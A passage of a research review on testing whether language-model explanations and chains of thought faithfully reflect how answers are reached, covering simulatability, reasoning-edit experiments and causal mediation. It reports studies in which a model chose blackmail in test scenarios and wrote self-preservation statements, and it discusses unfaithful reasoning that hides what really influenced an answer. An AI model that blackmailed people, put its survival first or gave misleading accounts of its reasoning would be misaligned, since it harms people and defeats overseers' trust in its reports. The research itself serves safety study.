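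Using a separate classifier also causes problems, because isolated words are an unusual input. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give an example in which a model is more confident that a film review is positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full snippet. They tested four small language models on six datasets in which people had marked the important words. Sufficiency scores did not predict how well a model could learn to find those words, or whether training it to attend to them would improve its answers. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly captures the influence of the words left out.

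### Predicting behaviour on other inputs

Most recent work has replaced attempts to filter out leaks with a different test. The observer already knows what the system did on one input and has to predict what it will do on another. This is counterfactual simulatability. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses, a predictor P makes two guesses about the answer to a changed input x′:

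- without the explanation: P(x, a, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, a, r, x′)

Here x is the original input, a is the system's answer to it, and r is the explanation. An explanation that restates a gives the predictor no new information, since the predictor has a in both cases. The predictor is usually a general language model that needs no special training, unlike the simulators in LAS and REV.

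*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still uses the older approach. It trains a simulator with the same architecture as the model it imitates, and avoids leakage by using explanations that only identify parts of the input, because a written explanation could give away the answer.

The measurement depends heavily on which changed inputs are chosen. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that outputs that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor also has to know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction may then be due to missing knowledge rather than a poor explanation. Inserting random words can instead produce inputs that nobody would send.

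### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues took their changed inputs from real data. They used seven datasets, each involving a yes-or-no decision or a choice between two outcomes, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or which group of people a vehicle should hit. They used templates to turn each row into a short description. For six of the datasets, the changed input was another real row that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level. The seventh, which contained moral dilemmas, needed a separate procedure. Each dataset provided 1,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, for a total of 7,000.

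They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered the original question and explained its answer, and separately answered the changed question. Five models acted as predictors: two from OpenAI, two from Google and one from the Qwen family. Four of these five were also among the 18 under test. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

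NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, 0% no benefit, and a negative value that the explanations made predictions worse.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Highly misleading |
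|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Across all 18 models, average NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but not among the proprietary ones. NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

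Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice what the explanations achieved.

An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors read it and guess wrong, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The predictors could have guessed wrong without the explanation too, so this figure is not the share of cases in which an explanation caused the mistake. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a stricter definition, calling a chain of thought actively harmful if the simulator is right without it and wrong with it.

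Part of the gain may come from explanations making the model's original answer seem unlikely to change, without conveying much about the rule behind it. Predictors often expected an answer to have changed when it had not. One made this mistake in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. The better predictors made it less often and also gained less from explanations, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as a predictor by 4.8 points and Qwen 3 32B's by 11.9.

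To test whether any plausible explanation would suffice, Mayne and colleagues took the top three models in each family and replaced each of their explanations with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
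| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge. But explanations borrowed from systems that had no part in the decision still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain.

### Results that do not agree

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations help language-model judges predict a model's answers, and found the same for people. The human participants saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question, and guessed the robot's next answer before and after reading its explanation. Among the language-model judges, a weak one gained about 30 percentage points and a strong one about 15. The judges could decline to guess if they decided the material did not support one, so part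 of their gain may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately.

The results are much less encouraging for behaviour that is harder to anticipate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of possible results from code that generates a random number. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

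Karvonen and colleagues then asked other models to predict whether particular edits would change such behaviours. The predictors always received the conversation, and in some runs also the model's own explanation of what it had done. The explanations did not help any of the five predictors, for either of the two models tested. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

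Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the type of task. A patient description has a few labelled features, and an explanation can list the important ones. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, and the investigators had chosen behaviours that were already puzzling.

A rationale can also fail to improve predictions because of the predictor. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had to imitate text classifiers, including some that sort biographies by profession or reviews by sentiment. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations,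 scored above 70%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

Adding explanations changed the simulators' predictions very little. For one set of professions, a method that described "dentist" through words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" got the same average score as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Poché and colleagues think the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but the results do not prove that they ignore the explanations.

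Replacing class names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", should force simulators to use the explanations. Under these conditions, the explanation that worked best was one that linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It revealed the hidden name without describing how the classifier worked, which is a form of leakage that the protocol was supposed to prevent. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation in every such test to check whether it performs best.

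### Does predicting other actions show more?

Testing an explanation on changed inputs is a stricter test than checking whether it matches the model's action on one input. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. Anyone reading this would predict the choice correctly. But the show was first on the list. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected no change when the researchers moved the show to the end, but the model then chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

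For the same reason, a good score on changed inputs is some evidence that a rationale is accurate. The evidence is stronger when the changes separate the stated factor from others that could explain the action. Suppose a car brakes for the stripes of a crossing while its screen shows "pedestrian ahead". The text will predict the braking well as long as people and stripes appear together, but not at an empty crossing. Drawing changed inputs from real data keeps them realistic, but features that tend to vary together in the world may also do so in the test. The limit of two changed features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

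NSG doesn't measure whether the explanation influenced the answer. It depends only on the original input and answer, the explanation, and the changed input and its answer. Two systems that give the same answers and explanations therefore get the same NSG, even if only one of them bases its answers on its explanations. The model also doesn't see its earlier explanation when it answers the changed question.

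In some experiments, rationales carried information about actions they had not caused. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so many of the explanations could not have influenced the answers they explained. They also borrowed explanations from other models, which were never part of the original model's computation, and these still produced most of the gain in that study. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations written after the answer improved the weak judge's accuracy by an average of 31.5 points, compared with 30.2 for chains of thought.

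A defender of these measures can reply that they were never meant to detect whether the text affects the action. Someone deciding whether to rely on a medical system may care more about how it will treat the next patient than about whether its written reasoning affects its decisions. An explanation that correctly summarises the system's behaviour is useful to that person whether or not it influences that behaviour.

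The distinction becomes more important when developers train on such a measure. Hase and Potts reward chains of thought that help a simulator predict a model's answer to a changed question. In one version, they add a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the simulator predicts what the model would answer without it. If the chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to say whether the cue mattered and trains on the new text. This raised a combined measure of correct detections and avoided false alarms by about 35 points, but the improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. With more general changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

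Hase and Potts want the model to admit when it follows the professor, but they do not try to stop it from doing so. A chain of thought can earn the reward by reporting an influence that acts on the answer directly through the prompt. The chain of thought can therefore become much more predictive even if the answer depends on it no more than before.

### The correlational counterfactual test

Some measures combine correlation with intervention. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) started from an existing test that inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. An explanation that copies the whole input can never fail, because it includes the inserted word. The test also treats a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as important and one from 1% to 49% as unimportant, because only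 the first changes which of two answers is more likely.

The correlational counterfactual test measures the size of each shift instead. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of answer a before and after the insertion, the impact is the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It runs from −1 to 1. To score high, explanations must mention the words that mattered and leave out those that didn't.

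In one example, the model is given a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage and has to decide whether it supports or contradicts the statement that the horses are scrawny. It first explains that they could be scrawny or not. When the researchers insert "joyous" before "horses", the probabilities shift by 0.7, and the model now explains that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny. The reasoning is poor, but the explanation mentions the word that changed the answer.

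The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. Llama 2 70B did best on the older test when answering a set of multiple-choice questions, where its explanations omitted an influential word only 24.1% of the time. But the correlation there was 0.083, because the explanations repeated much of the input and mentioned unimportant words almost as often as influential ones. On the sentence pairs that include the horses, the correlation was 0.411.

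Inserting a word is an intervention, so a shift in the answer shows that the word had an effect. The correlation shows how well the explanations track such effects. The test therefore checks one aspect of the explanations' accuracy, though it covers only whether they mention the word, not what they say about it. Because the test does not intervene on the explanation, it cannot show that the explanation affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues make the same distinction, between "explanatory" and "causal" faithfulness, and set out to measure only the first. With Llama 2 70B, explanations written after the answer scored higher than those written before it on two of the three datasets.

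## Changing the rationale to see whether the action changes

To find out whether an explanation affects an answer, someone has to change the explanation and leave everything before it alone. For an input x and two rationales r and r′, the effect of the switch is the distance between two distributions of the action:

Effect = TVD( P(A | do(R = r), X = x), P(A | do(R = r′), X = x) )

TVD is again the total variation distance, but here the edits are to the rationale instead of the input. In car 2, where the brakes follow the text 82% of the time, switching the text from "obstacle" to "clear" has an effect of 0.64. In car 1, where the screen and the brakes get separate signals, the effect is zero. Interventional faithfulness is the degree to which the action depends on the rationale in this sense. Researchers look for a large effect when they change what the reasoning claims and a small one when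 they change only its wording. Some test driving models this way by supplying rationales that contradict the scene.

An experiment can use this notation and still intervene on the wrong thing. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, wanted to keep only causal rationales as worked examples for later prompts. They turned each rationale into a program, ran it with the numbers from a similar problem and checked whether the answer was right. With Llama 3 8B on maths problems, this kept 52% of the rationales, compared with 86% for a filter that only required a correct answer. But the answer to the second problem comes from running the program, not from the model that wrote the rationale. A post-hoc rationale that describes a valid method would pass, even if the model had guessed its original answer.

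### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

Many current tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which edited the reasoning in four ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still used all four in November 2026. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, the question is what 5! equals, and the original reasoning multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 to reach 120.

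| Test | Edit | Answer in the illustration | Expected if the answer depends on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | 50 | changes |
| Adding a mistake | Make the product 100 and let the model continue | 100 | changes |
| Paraphrasing | Write "times" instead of "x" and let the model continue | 120 | stays the same |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | 100 | changes |

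Paraphrasing the rationale tests whether its wording carries hidden information, since rewording would probably destroy that information. Replacing the rationale with filler tests whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens to process before it answers.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where they cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

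| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The algebra answers depended heavily on the reasoning, while the easy science answers hardly depended on it at all. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on text completion it lowered accuracy. Filler did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original.

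Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. Their reasoning samples averaged four sentences, while current models often write hundreds.

### Does the score track accuracy instead?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This measure takes less computation than the truncation and mistake tests, and it predicted their results well. Among the models they compared, one with 13 billion parameters changed its answers most, and larger ones changed them less. They concluded that more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning.

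Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other model families and found similar trends in some of them. They noticed that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning even when it hasn't solved the problem beforehand. To correct for this, they divided the match rate by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness.

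However, part of that correlation comes from the correction. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and reasoning never changes either model's answers. One always picks A, so it picks the same letter after every shuffle and scores 1/1 = 1. The other is always right, so its letter stays the same after only about a quarter of random shuffles, and it scores 1/0.25 = 4. The second model is rated four times as unfaithful because it is accurate. Without the correction, the correlation with accuracy was close to zero (R² = 0.025).

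Bentham and colleagues also suggest that larger models may store the knowledge that the reasoning would supply. If so, their answers depend less on the text, and a test that compares answers with and without it would correctly measure that weaker dependence. The result would not be evidence about whether the text describes how the model gets its answers.

### Deleting selected words

For rationales that consist of words selected from the input, the counterpart to sufficiency is comprehensiveness, which deletes the selected words instead of keeping only those. Shanklin and colleagues trace both tests to DeYoung and colleagues. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the full text x, and let R be the selected words:

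Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A faithful selection should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness.

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", and a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if it sees either word and 0.50 if it sees neither. If the rationale is "superb", sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both zero. Zero is the best possible result for sufficiency, but for comprehensiveness it means that deleting "superb" doesn't change the probability. If the rationale contains both words, sufficiency is still zero and comprehensiveness rises to 0.45. A single deletion therefore can't show that "superb" was irrelevant, because "moving" may have been enough to keep the probability the same.

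If a predictor sees only the words selected as the rationale, deleting some of them changes the rationale itself. An ordinary classifier reads the full input, so deleting those words changes the input instead. This tests whether the rationale identifies the words the classifier relied on, not whether the rationale had any effect.

### Breaking the Chain

With ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer:

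- Grading chemistry answers: the model fills in a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- Checking factual claims: the model answers yes-or-no questions about the evidence, and those answers determine the verdict.
- Checking claims about a table: the model writes a query, and running it gives true or false.
- Predicting what a piece of code returns: the model writes a trace, a list of each variable's value at each step, and the trace determines the result.

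The researchers tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. The researchers then edited the structure, placed it at the start of the model's reply and had the model add only the final answer. They kept the original input in the prompt.

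One function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, a model that follows the trace will answer 14, while one that ignores it and works from the code will still answer 8.

Somov and colleagues measured how often the answer followed from the model's own structure, and how often it did so both before and after the edit. The gap between the two is the share of cases where the model was consistent at first but not after the edit. They put the average gap at around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Simple averages over all twelve models are slightly different:

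| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| Factual claims | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| Table claims | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

A gap can appear even when a model takes the edit into account. Suppose a model always works from the checklist but miscounts at random 20% of the time. It will be consistent 80% of the time before the edit, 80% after it and 64% both times, a gap of 16 points. The separate rates before and after the edit are therefore more informative. They are similar on grading, and on table claims the models were more consistent after the edit than before.

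The evidence that models bypass the structure is stronger for code than for grading. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own code traces 74% of the time but with edited traces only 17% of the time. On grading, it was consistent 83% of the time both before and after editing. A model that can work out what the code does without writing a trace may produce a correct trace and a correct answer separately. The two match because both depend on the code, and editing the trace breaks the match. In grading, it is harder to arrive at the exact score without counting the checklist items.

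#### Corrections and deliberate errors

If a model's structure was right, the researchers introduced an error, which they call a counterfactual edit. If it was wrong, they corrected it. Models followed the counterfactual edits more often than the corrections, especially in grading and table claims. This is surprising at first, because a model that takes its answer from the input should follow corrections more easily, since they agree with the input and the introduced errors conflict with it.

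The two edits apply to different cases, though. Corrections are only possible where the model has already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder. If the model misread a student's answer while filling in the checklist, it may misread it again when grading. The asymmetry could come partly from these cases being harder rather than from the direction of the edit.

#### Handing the rule to a tool

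For eight of the models, Somov and colleagues also had an external tool apply the rule. The model only had to copy the checklist, query or trace into a request to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, and on factual claims it fell from as much as 63 points to 3 or less.

Somov and colleagues mostly attribute the original gaps to the difficulty of applying the rule, but for code they conclude that capable models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the input. If the goal is for a doctor's edit to a checklist to change the diagnosis, the tool helps under either explanation.

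#### Instructions and training

A model that answers 8 despite the edited trace is right about what the code returns, and the standard prompt did not mention that the structure might be edited. Somov and colleagues therefore told models to prioritize the structure, even over common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised the share of cases that were consistent both times from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims.

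They also trained two models to prefer answers that follow an edited structure over answers that stick to the original. On grading, this raised the same share for Qwen-3 8B from 52% to 73%. On factual claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but its consistency both before and after the edit went from 31% to 29%. On that task, training made the model's answers match its original checklists much more often but did not make them follow edited checklists more reliably.

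### When the action stays the same

Suppose a car's camera software detects a pedestrian, sends a signal straight to the brakes and also writes "pedestrian ahead", which the planner reads. Either the signal or the text is enough to make the car brake, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. If an engineer changes the text to "clear", the car still brakes. If she restores the text and cuts the signal, it still brakes. It stops braking only if she changes the text and cuts the signal at the same time. If she tested only one at a time, she might conclude that neither had any effect, although together they account for the braking.

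By the definition used so far, this text is not a causal rationale for this input, because changing it would not change the action. Theories of actual causation instead address what caused an event on a particular occasion. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave an influential definition in 2005. Roughly, one event is a cause of another if both happened and, with certain other variables held fixed, the second would not have happened without the first.

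The result depends on which values the other variables may take. The 2005 version allows some values they did not actually have. With the signal held off, the car brakes if the text is "pedestrian ahead" but not if it is "clear", so the text is a cause of the braking. The signal is also a cause, by the same reasoning. In 2015, Halpern proposed a version that holds other variables only at their actual values. The signal was actually on, so changing the text alone still makes no difference, and the text is only part of a cause that also includes the signal. Under either version, finding that changing the text changed nothing does not show that the text played no part.

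Now suppose the planner acts on the text only if the signal hasn't already applied the brakes. The signal arrives, so the planner never sends its command. Under both versions, the signal is a cause and the text is not. The signal counts because, with the planner's command held at its actual value of "not sent", the car wouldn't brake without the signal.

| How the car works | Change the text to "clear" | Cut the signal | Do both | Did the text help to cause the braking? |
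|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal and the text each suffice | brakes | brakes | doesn't brake | yes |
| The text is only a backup | brakes | brakes | doesn't brake | no |
| Nothing reads the text | brakes | doesn't brake | doesn't brake | no |

The car with a backup responds to all three experiments exactly as the overdetermined car does. To tell them apart, the engineer has to check the steps between the text and the brakes to see whether the planner sent a command.

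A language model that knows an answer from memory and also reads it in its own reasoning may or may not use that reasoning. The near-zero scores on easy science questions therefore show that the model rarely needed the reasoning, but not that it made no use of it. Measuring the answer's probability can detect an effect when the reasoning makes the model more confident without changing its choice. Harder questions also help, because the model is less able to answer them directly from the input. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, random reasoning barely affected GPT-4's addition but ruined its multiplication.

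*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls a chain of reasoning sufficient if it is enough to produce the correct answer, and a particular step necessary if the answer requires it. The text in the overdetermined car is sufficient but not necessary.

### When the action changes

If the action changes after an edit to the rationale, the edited text affected the action, but this may not show that the rationale has any effect in normal use. Suppose a car's screen normally shows either "obstacle" or "clear", and which one it shows doesn't affect the brakes. The car also has a safety feature that stops it if the screen shows anything unreadable. If an engineer replaces "clear" with random letters, the car brakes, so P(A | do(R = r), X = x) does change with r. But switching between "obstacle" and "clear", the only texts the car normally produces, makes no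 difference to the braking.

Truncation and filler create a similar problem for language models. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) note that cutting off an explanation can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence. If the answer then becomes less probable, the strange input may be responsible rather than the loss of a reason. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly on some tasks when they used long rows of dots as filler, and they also suggested that the strange input was the cause.

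Editing a rationale can also change the answer through a sentence that states the answer, rather than through the reasoning before it. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the inserted mistake leads to a result of 6%, which is not among the options. The model then writes that the answer is therefore choice C, 4.67%, and picks C. The edit affected the answer, but the model may only have copied the letter from the last sentence. To check this, a researcher could keep the earlier mistake and remove the sentence that names the choice.

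Unnatural edits can also hide an effect, because the model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that might deter it, such as an expression of doubt or a mention of the consequences. These sentences were handwritten or came from different models or from the same model in another context, and they hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and used those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

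In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences also more often had no effect on the text immediately after them (24.5%, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model generated itself).

This kind of resampling produces only text that the model might write, so it is a better test than handwritten edits of what the reasoning does in normal use. Handwritten edits are still the right test for someone who plans to correct the reasoning by hand. For example, a doctor who edits a checklist needs to know how the model responds to the doctor's words, even if the model would never have written them.

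### Which sentences matter?

Resampling can also measure the importance of a single sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to ten difficult maths problems, one correct and one incorrect for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations where the replacement sentence had a different meaning, then compared the final answers in the two sets.

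When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the model's reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than calculations. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. Forcing an answer measures how much the model has worked out so far, while resampling includes everything that a sentence leads the model to write later. Replacing a calculation may make little difference even if the answer depends on it, because a model that has already chosen a plan will soon do the calculation anyway.

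This is another form of redundancy, and it can make an important idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues dealt with it by resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. With this method, planning sentences had the largest effects in the blackmail scenario. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision.

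Macar and colleagues conclude that the model's statements about its own survival do not meaningfully drive the blackmail, and they think this challenges the hypothesis that self-preservation drives it. But the experiment tested only the effect of the statements. Training could have given the model a tendency to protect itself that affects its plans whether or not it writes about survival.

Other researchers corrupt individual steps directly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses arithmetic errors in maths problems, swapped entities in logic problems and wrong nesting depths in sequences of brackets. It includes only cases where the model's final answer was correct, a kind of restriction that raised the measured rate of appropriate changes in Pan and Pan's experiments.

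### Testing the tests

Checking a faithfulness test requires rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no such ground truth exists for chains of thought, so all current measures are proxies. Researchers have tried two substitutes for this ground truth.

One method relies on human judgement. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts could not see how the models reached their answers, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or a one-sided explanation.

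Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with a score that removes one step at a time and measures the average change in the answer's probability. A useful score should be lower for unfaithful reasoning. When they compared a random unfaithful example with a random faithful one, the unfaithful example scored lower only 34.9% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so unfaithful reasoning tended to score higher. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the probability by 0.23 on average when the experts considered the reasoning faithful, and by 0.41 when they considered it post hoc.

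Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is deleted. The answer would then be overdetermined, because the question and the remaining text are enough to produce it. A justification written to fit a particular answer may lack that support, so the answer depends more on each part of the text.

This result is a good reason not to use step removal to predict expert labels. The score may still be right about dependence, because the experts were judging something else. A reader can see that a chain of thought skips a step, but not what the answer would have been if a step had been removed.

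The other substitute is to edit the model's knowledge. Zaman and Srivastava made pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. If one model is edited so that Rihanna is a researcher and the other so that she is a lawyer, both should answer that she is not a singer. An explanation that mentions research should be faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. They checked how often seven measures scored the faithful explanation higher, using four tasks and two models.

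No measure was significantly above 50% in every comparison. The filler test was correct 82% of the time with one model on simple facts, but 28% of the time with the other. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 50% in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. Some of the worst scores are due to ties, which Zaman and Srivastava count as failures. Measures that give only a yes or a no often rate both explanations the same. When they scored the filler test by whether the answer changed, rather than by how far its probability moved, the test's success rate fell from 82% to 0.8%.

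Even a perfect measure of influence might do badly on this benchmark. The two explanations differ in accuracy, since only one gives the reason the researchers supplied. But a model told that Rihanna is a researcher could still be strongly influenced by a text that calls her a lawyer.

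## Measuring how much of an input's effect passes through the rationale

Editing a rationale shows how strongly the action depends on the text, but not how much of the input's effect on the action passes through the text. In the car whose software writes "wet road" on every trip, changing the text would change the speed. But the text is the same in any weather, so none of the road's effect on the speed passes through it. An input acts through a rationale only if the rationale depends on the input and the action depends on the rationale. Mediation analysis measures these two dependencies together.

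### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined three effects of changing an input. For a car, the change might be from a clear road to one with an obstacle:

- The total effect is the change in braking when an obstacle appears and the text responds as usual.
- The natural direct effect is the change in braking when an obstacle appears but the text stays as it would have been on a clear road.
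- The natural indirect effect is the change in braking when the road stays clear but the text becomes what it would have been with an obstacle.

Let O be 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if not. R(o) is the text that the software would write if O = o, and A(o, r) is 1 if the car would brake with the road in state o and the text set to r. E is the average over occasions. Then

Total effect = E[A(1, R(1))] − E[A(0, R(0))]

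Natural direct effect = E[A(1, R(0))] − E[A(0, R(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[A(0, R(1))] − E[A(0, R(0))]

One of Pearl's examples is sex discrimination in hiring, where qualifications are the mediator. The direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as if they came from women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men.

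A *controlled* direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. With aspirin fixed at a normal dose, the controlled direct effect is positive.

### A worked example

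Suppose a car encounters an obstacle half the time. Its screen shows "obstacle" with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. With R = 1 for "obstacle" and R = 0 for "clear", the probability of braking is

P(A = 1 | O, R) = 0.1 + 0.6·O + 0.2·R

With an obstacle, the car brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88. On a clear road, the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The total effect is the difference, 0.76.

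The direct effect is the change in braking when an obstacle appears but the screen still shows "obstacle" only 10% of the time. The car then brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.72, which is 0.60 above the normal clear-road probability. The indirect effect is the change when the road is clear but the screen shows "obstacle" 90% of the time. The car then brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, which is 0.16 above the same baseline. About a fifth of the road's effect on braking therefore passes through the text.

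A log of texts and braking overstates the text's effect. The car brakes 84% of the time when the screen shows "obstacle" and 16% of the time when it shows "clear", a difference of 68 percentage points. But overwriting "clear" with "obstacle" makes braking only 20 points more likely. The other 48 points arise because the screen usually shows "obstacle" when there is one, and the car brakes for obstacles whatever the screen shows. Under the strict standard that Foutter and colleagues set for driving models, the obstacle's direct effect on braking would have to be zero.

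### When the parts don't add up

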